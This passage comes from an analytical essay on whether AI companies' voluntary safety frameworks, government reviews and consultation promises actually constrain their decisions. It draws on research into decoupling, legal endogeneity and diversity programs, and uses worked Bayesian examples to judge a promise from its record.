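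Other companies could draw their own conclusions. Suppose a month's delay would cost a developer $100 million. It thinks that refusing a review would raise the probability of a $2 billion shutdown by 10 percentage points. The expected cost of refusing is

0.1 × $2 billion = $200 million,

so the developer agrees to the review even though no law requires it. The export order did not punish Anthropic for refusing a review, as far as the public record shows, so the added risk is a guess. But a company cannot rule it out, and officials do not have to threaten anyone openly.

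Events later that month fit this reasoning. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of US companies, apparently at the government's request. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) cited this and the withdrawal of Fable as confirmation that the order had created an involuntary approval system. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that, by mid-July, the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

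Anthropic was already selling a model and had to stop, which is much clearer evidence of a real constraint than anything the state laws have produced. However, it is hard to say what the constraint is, because the administration has not published the rules. It reportedly finished the framework in early August (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*). In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026), published in the legal publication Lawfare, said that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

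A secret rule is hard to apply evenly or to challenge. In June, Lawfare noted that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. It also quoted Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to break with Anthropic. Officials could use the same power to make models safer or to punish a company. The Atlantic Council added that export controls suit this purpose poorly because they normally target particular uses, such as developing a weapon, and do not take a service away from a whole class of users.

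The voluntary label may also make the system less accountable. A company that loses a license can usually demand reasons and appeal. If it delays a release "voluntarily", there may be no official decision to appeal. Lawfare argued that Congress would have to set proper standards if the federal government intended to allow or block models. According to Spencer Fane, one federal bill would require transparency reports and independent verification but would also override state laws on frontier AI safety for three years.

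### Can a weak promise become stronger?

No statute or export-control order backs the *Paris Call for AI Safety and Security*, which six countries and ten companies signed on November 9, 2026. Signatories, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web reported that the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

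Research on human rights treaties suggests that such a promise could still matter. In *Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (2005), Emilie Hafner-Burton and Kiyoteru Tsutsui studied government repression around the world from 1976 to 1999. Governments that ratified human rights treaties did not generally treat people better afterward, and sometimes treated them worse. But countries whose citizens belonged to more international nongovernmental organizations had better records. They called this "the paradox of empty promises," in which governments sign treaties for show, but the treaties help make human rights a standard that activists can use against those governments.

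The Soviet Union signed the Helsinki Final Act in 1975, a nonbinding agreement that included commitments on human rights. The following year, dissidents in Moscow founded a group to document violations. They could cite the commitments their government had made, but these gave them little protection, and the authorities imprisoned or exiled many of the group's members.

The statistical evidence is open to dispute. Countries with many nongovernmental organizations also tend to be freer in other ways, and a study cannot fully separate the two. Christopher Fariss (2014) argued that human rights monitors had become stricter over time, which made governments' records look worse than they were. After adjusting for this, he found that countries that had ratified the UN treaty against torture had better records. *Justice Lost!* (2007), a later paper by Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui, found that treaties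 did little, even many years after ratification, in the most repressive countries, where activists have too little freedom to hold governments to their promises.

State AI laws give some support to the hopeful view. In SB 53, the California Legislature noted that major developers had voluntarily established frameworks, but that not all of them reported enough. It then made the practice mandatory, and Illinois added audits. Legislators thus used a voluntary measure as a model for regulation, whereas they would have dropped the subject if the measure had preempted regulation.

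Other laws became weaker as they developed. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill that would have forbidden developers to release models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 53 followed a year later without that ban, and New York repealed a similar ban before it took effect. Legislators may have accepted published frameworks because they could not get a limit, or the frameworks may have made a limit seem less necessary. The history of the bills fits both explanations.

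### When courts accept procedures as compliance

The sociologist Lauren Edelman found that a law can also become weaker after it passes. US law forbids employers to discriminate, but for years it gave them little guidance on how to show they were complying. Companies created equal opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures. Personnel managers and lawyers promoted these as what the law required, and judges gradually accepted them as evidence that an employer treated people fairly. Edelman called this process, in which the organizations a law regulates help determine what it means, legal endogeneity.

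In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Edelman and colleagues searched 1,024 federal employment discrimination decisions from 1965 to 1999 for cases in which judges treated a company's procedures as evidence of compliance without examining whether they worked. Such deference became more common over time and was most likely when the people suing had little power. In 1998, the Supreme Court gave procedures a formal role in some harassment cases. An employer could avoid liability for a supervisor's conduct by showing that it had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the employee had unreasonably failed to use the available procedure.

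Good procedures can reduce discrimination, so judges can reasonably consider them. Edelman objects that many judges did not check whether the procedures worked. Her sample leaves out disputes that settled before a judge wrote an opinion, and employees with strong evidence might have done better in those.

An AI company could benefit in the same way. Suppose its model helps someone carry out an attack, and victims sue the company for negligence. The company shows the court its published framework and three audit reports confirming that it followed the framework. A judge who knows little about AI may find the reports persuasive, even though they don't establish that the safeguards were adequate. Auditors are supposed to follow accepted standards and best practices, which developers will probably help write because the field is new.

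The three state laws contain some protection against this. Each adds its duties to those under other laws without replacing them, so a company cannot claim automatic immunity by complying. Victims can still argue that a reasonable developer would have done more. But they must persuade a court to look beyond the company's paperwork, which judges became less inclined to do, according to Edelman's research.

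Legislators could set a standard that does not come from the companies. New York's *Senate Bill 10456* (2026), introduced in May and sent to committee, would require the state's new AI office to set minimum standards for safety frameworks by July 1, 2028. The office would have to seek feedback from academics, civil society and AI developers before writing the standards, but it would make the decision itself.

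## Which signs show whether a process promise will constrain?

A company can hold every meeting it promised and still make the same decisions it would have made without them. Sociologists call the general problem decoupling, and Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguish two kinds. In policy–practice decoupling, an organization adopts a policy but doesn't carry it out. For example, the call center company promises to meet the union about call scoring but never schedules a meeting. In means–ends decoupling, the organization carries out the policy, but the policy doesn't achieve its purpose. This would be the case if the company met the union every month but the software kept misjudging accents.

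Bromley and Powell argue that means–ends decoupling has become more common and does more damage. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) gives the example of Nestlé, which made a serious effort to monitor and remedy child labor. According to Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), even a gap between policy and practice need not be deliberate. Managers' sincerity is therefore a poor guide to whether their promise will change anything.

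An outsider can learn more by asking seven questions about how the promise works. The evidence is strongest on enforcement, where researchers have compared hundreds of organizations, and weaker on the other questions. A company's record of keeping a promise could in principle show whether the promise constrains it, but a new promise has no record.

### Who can enforce the promise, and with what remedy?

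Employers' experience is useful here because they have often responded to complaints about discrimination by adopting procedures. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) studied 708 private workplaces in the United States from 1971 to 2002. It combined annual federal reports on the race and sex of each workforce with a survey of when each workplace adopted any of seven kinds of diversity program. It measured changes in the makeup of management within each workplace, so that lasting differences between employers would not distort the results.

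Employers who sign federal contracts must follow affirmative action rules. Signing a contract did not, by itself, increase the representation of white women, black women or black men in management. But after federal officials reviewed an employer's compliance, the odds that a manager was a white woman rose by about 8 percent, as did the odds that a manager was a black man. (The odds are the number of managers from a group divided by the number of other managers.) After a discrimination lawsuit, the odds rose for all three groups, by 3 to 15 percent. Employers who get sued may have more room to improve, which could explain part of the increase after lawsuits.

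Short and Toffel's findings on inspections and air pollution support the same conclusion. So does the poor pollution record of the chemical industry's early voluntary program, which had no explicit penalties. No other sign has this much statistical support from separate fields.

Whether a promise constrains a company depends on the remedy as well as on who enforces it. The arbitrator in Sony's agreement with its animators can award money but cannot restrict an AI system, while a French judge can order one switched off. The possibility of such an order can constrain a company before a judge issues one, as when CS Group held back its new software while it waited for a ruling.

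People inside an organization can also make a promise harder to neglect. Kalev and colleagues found the broadest gains where employers had made somebody responsible for results:

| Program | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity committee | +19% | +27% | +12% |
| Full-time diversity staff | +11% | +13% | +14% |
| Affirmative action plan | +9% | No clear change | +4% |
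| Diversity training | No clear change | −7% | No clear change |
| Diversity ratings for managers | +6% | No clear change | −8% |

These are changes in odds, and some of those odds were very low to begin with. A committee, for example, raised black women's estimated share of management from 1.4 to 1.8 percent. The data cannot show whether anyone reached the top jobs. But none of these programs required employers to promote anyone, so they are good evidence that a process can change outcomes without a binding limit.

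Diversity training had quite different results at federal contractors, which typically have to put somebody in charge of compliance, than at other employers. At contractors, the odds of being a manager rose after training by about 11 percent for white women and 9 percent for black men. At other employers, the odds fell for white and black women. Employers who cared more about diversity might have both appointed staff and promoted more women, so Kalev and colleagues also compared only workplaces that adopted a given program at some point, and got similar results.

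Karnofsky (2026) gives an inside account of the same effect at an AI company. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he writes that Anthropic made its models harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons than it would have without something very much like its safety framework. The Responsible Scaling Officer met regularly with engineers, customer support and the companies that resell the models to coordinate the work, since many of them had other priorities. Karnofsky helped run the policy, so he is not neutral, but he also doubts whether this goal deserved all the effort it received. He reports that the urgency disappeared when the company turned to the next level of safeguards, which seemed daunting and abstract. Having someone in charge apparently helped most when staff thought they could reach the goal.

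### What happens if the two sides disagree?

An outsider can usually find the fallback rule easily by looking for the sentence that begins "if the parties do not agree." If there isn't one, the deployer normally goes ahead without agreement.

Many of the cases support this sign. Actors can stop a studio from dubbing them with a digital replica, but they can only discuss a license to train AI on their performances. Village councils in India's Niyamgiri hills rejected a mine, and the government refused permission for it. Facebook's users twice voted against new policies, which the company adopted anyway. The Tellico Dam comes closest to an experiment because it was subject to both a duty to study and a substantive ban, and only the ban took an act of Congress to overcome.

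Groups with bargaining power tend to win both better fallback rules and better results, so this evidence doesn't establish that the rules cause the results. The writers who struck for 148 days might have kept AI out of their scripts for a while even under a weaker clause. To isolate the effect of the rules, researchers would need to compare groups of similar bargaining power under different rules, and nobody appears to have done this for technology clauses.

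### Does consultation come before the money?

Suppose call-scoring software would save the company $3 million and cost $2.5 million to buy. During consultation, employees show that correcting its errors will cost the company another $1 million. If the company has not yet bought the software, it expects to lose money,

$3 million − $2.5 million − $1 million = −$0.5 million,

and drops the plan. If it has already paid, the purchase price is gone either way. Using the software is then worth $3 million − $1 million = $2 million, so the company keeps it. The employees gave the same information in both cases.

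Outsiders can often tell when money was committed from the date of a purchase contract or building permit, or from the start of a software license. The public announcement is less useful, because port operators and US agencies have announced plans after making the main investment. If software is sold by subscription, employees get another chance to influence the decision when the license comes up for renewal.

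Several cases fit this reasoning, but the Jackdaw gas field is the only one where officials decided twice whether to approve the project, once before the developer built it and once after. They approved it both times, but the wartime energy shortage may also have influenced the second approval, so nobody can tell how much the money already spent affected it.

### Who can change the promise?

One sign is whether the company can repeal the promise without an outsider's agreement. Anthropic could and did repeal its pledge to pause, as Google dropped its list of banned AI applications and Facebook ended its users' right to vote. By contrast, Politico could not delete the AI clause from its union contract when the clause became inconvenient.

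Readers can easily miss this weakness. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that many people took Anthropic's pledge to be binding despite its exception, and they fault the company for not correcting that impression. Williams and Freund themselves had already thought a pause unlikely.

Karnofsky makes a reasonable case for leaving room to revise promises. A promise about a fast-moving technology can commit a company to the wrong measures, and staff who think a requirement is pointless may follow its wording and ignore its purpose. He worries that Anthropic's focus on protecting model weights led it to neglect duller kinds of security. But a promise can be open to revision without the company being free to change it alone. Unions and employers often change their contracts, by agreement or when the old one expires.

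The content and timing of revisions are more informative than their number. It matters whether each change made the promise stricter or looser, and whether it came just before the old wording would have applied. Anthropic revised its framework eight times between September 2023 and July 2026, but frequent revision has more than one possible explanation. Bromley and Powell expect organizations to keep reforming themselves when they cannot tell whether their procedures work, and a company that was learning from its mistakes would also revise often.

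The three repeals show that companies do drop promises they control, but not how often, because a policy that a company keeps for ten years does not make the news.

### What sets the process in motion, and who decides?

Some promises depend entirely on what their author believes. In his November 2026 essay, Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. No outsider can establish that the company believes this, so nobody could accuse it of breaking the promise.

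A better trigger for consultation is something other people can observe. The EU's 2024 directive on platform work, which covers people who find work through apps, requires consultation when a company introduces automated monitoring or decision-making systems, or substantially changes how it uses them. CMS suggests this as a model for deciding when a French employer has to consult again about upgraded software. A judge can settle disputes over what counts as substantial.

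France's general rule on "new technology" leaves more room for dispute, and judges have disagreed about how it applies to chatbots and pilot projects. Such uncertainty can make employers more careful. After a court treated a pilot project as a deployment, the law firm Ogletree told employers to assess the scope of their AI experiments carefully. But uncertainty can also mean that people aren't consulted at all. In Peru, officials consulted no one about mining for more than three years, despite a law that guaranteed consultation.

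An outsider can test a trigger by asking who would rule on a borderline case, such as the renamed call scores. Many companies and agencies have avoided a process by arguing that it did not apply. There is less evidence that going through the process would have changed their decisions.

### Do the people consulted get information and expert help?

Access to information seems likely to matter a great deal, since people cannot object to a risk they don't know about, but the evidence for this is weaker than the argument. American employers' councils in the 1920s had no access to company accounts and mostly collapsed, but they also had no other power, so lack of information may not be the reason. The law that made factories publish their toxic releases probably helped to reduce them, but it informed investors and campaigners as well as neighbors, so the neighbors' knowledge may not have caused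 the reduction.

The only evidence on whether an independent expert changes an AI rollout is the Infopro case, where an expert found management's plan incomplete and management then promised only training. CMS notes that French courts have been less consistent about the right to an expert than about consultation itself, so councils cannot count on getting one.

An expert's report may matter more when someone else can act on it. If the judge who later ordered Infopro to test its software had lacked the power to stop the layoffs, the company could have gone ahead with them regardless of the results.

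### Eight commitments compared

"Yes" means that the answer favors a real constraint.

| Commitment | Can an outsider enforce it? | Must the deployer wait for agreement? | Does it come before the spending? | Is it safe from repeal by its author? | Does an outsider judge when it applies? | Do those consulted get information? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico's union contract | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Both AI tools shut down |
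| Sony's consultation with animators | For money only | No | Not always | Yes | Yes | Partly, in confidence | No known change |
| French works council consultation | Yes | Only until it ends | In law, yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | At Infopro, a delay and promised training |
| US environmental review since December 2026 | Weakly | No | Usually | Yes | Partly | Yes | Too early to tell |
| Facebook's user votes | No | Only at 30% turnout | Yes | No | No | Partly | Facebook's own proposals adopted every time |
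| Oversight Board's recommendations | No | No | Sometimes | Partly | Partly | Partly | 34% at least partly carried out, with published proof |
| Anthropic's 2023 pause pledge | No | Yes, with an exception | Partly | No | No | Partly | Repealed in 2026 |
| Developers' frameworks under California's SB 53 | Yes, by fines | No | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | A complaint against OpenAI |

Anthropic's pledge proved weak because nobody else could enforce it or prevent its repeal. It had looked strong because, unlike most consultation promises, it described what would happen if safeguards were not ready. Politico's clause proved strong because an arbitrator could enforce it together with a substantive standard of human oversight, even though the clause looked weak because it gave the union no right to refuse. Still, about 21 months passed between the first grievances and the agreement that NewsGuild's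 *VICTORY* announced.

Counting the favorable answers would be a mistake because a single unfavorable one can cancel several of them, as the power to repeal Anthropic's strict fallback rule did. French consultation has the most favorable answers, but an employer can still do as it likes after consulting. Sony's arbitrator is independent and Sony cannot rewrite the agreement alone, but those protections only guarantee animators a conversation.

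The questions also come from the same cases as these commitments, so they would be expected to fit. A fairer test would use them to predict results that nobody yet knows. One such prediction is that Sony's animators will seldom change which AI tools the studio uses unless they gain leverage from somewhere else. If the studio regularly drops tools after consulting the animators, enforcement and fallback rules matter less than the older cases imply.

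### Has the process ever changed or stopped anything?

After a promise has been in force for a few years, an outsider can count how often it changed a decision. Suppose a constraining process changes 20 percent of decisions and an empty one changes 2 percent, because even a company that ignores its critics occasionally hears something useful. Also suppose that before looking at the record, the outsider thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the process is constraining.

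The company then makes ten decisions and changes none of them. A constraining process would produce this record with probability 0.8¹⁰, or 0.107, and an empty one with probability 0.98¹⁰, or 0.817. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the process is constraining is now

(0.3 × 0.107) ÷ (0.3 × 0.107 + 0.7 × 0.817) = 0.05.

If the outsider learns instead that the company changed at least one of the ten decisions, the corresponding probabilities are 0.893 and 0.183, and the chance becomes

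(0.3 × 0.893) ÷ (0.3 × 0.893 + 0.7 × 0.183) = 0.68.

One change in ten decisions raises the chance that the process will constrain to only 41 percent, because a constraining process would usually have produced more. Two changes raise it to 89 percent. An observer who hears that consultation "has led to changes" therefore needs to know how many changes there were, and out of how many decisions.

The 30 percent starting point is a guess, and answers to the other six questions can improve it. If an arbitrator can enforce the promise and the company cannot repeal it, an outsider might start at 60 percent. After ten decisions without a change, the chance that the promise will constrain the company would then be 16 percent, which is still low but three times as high as with a 30 percent start.

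The calculation can mislead when managers change plans before consultation begins. Suppose the constraining process still changes 20 percent of decisions, but managers make three quarters of those changes in advance. Outsiders then see changes in only 5 percent of decisions, so ten unchanged plans lower the chance that the process constrains from 30 percent to 24 percent, rather than to 5 percent.

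Staged concessions can make the number of changes useless as evidence. If a company with an empty process adds a feature it doesn't want to one proposal in five so that it can give the feature up later, its record will look the same as that of a constraining process. An outsider's estimate of the chance that the process will constrain the company then stays at 30 percent, however many changes there are. A dated budget, purchase order or internal design from before the consultation can help to show whether the company ever wanted the feature.

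A company may also hold back for reasons unrelated to its promise. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that Anthropic had decided to delay releases nine months after withdrawing its pledge to pause. If the pledge had still been in place, many observers would have credited it with the delay.

Most promises about new technology have short records. Facebook, for example, held only three votes before it abolished them. After two decisions without a change, the chance that a promise will constrain falls only from 30 to 22 percent. Even ten decisions can provide only as much evidence as one, if the same manager approves ten similar tools in a month for the same reason.

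The best-known cases are a poor sample too, since unions and campaigners publicize their victories. An empty process that covers 100 decisions has an 87 percent chance of changing at least one of them, and a company can cite that one in its annual report. Outsiders need the full list of decisions, including those that stayed the same. The Oversight Board's record of its recommendations comes closer than most, though outsiders cannot tell from it how many of the changes Meta would have made anyway.
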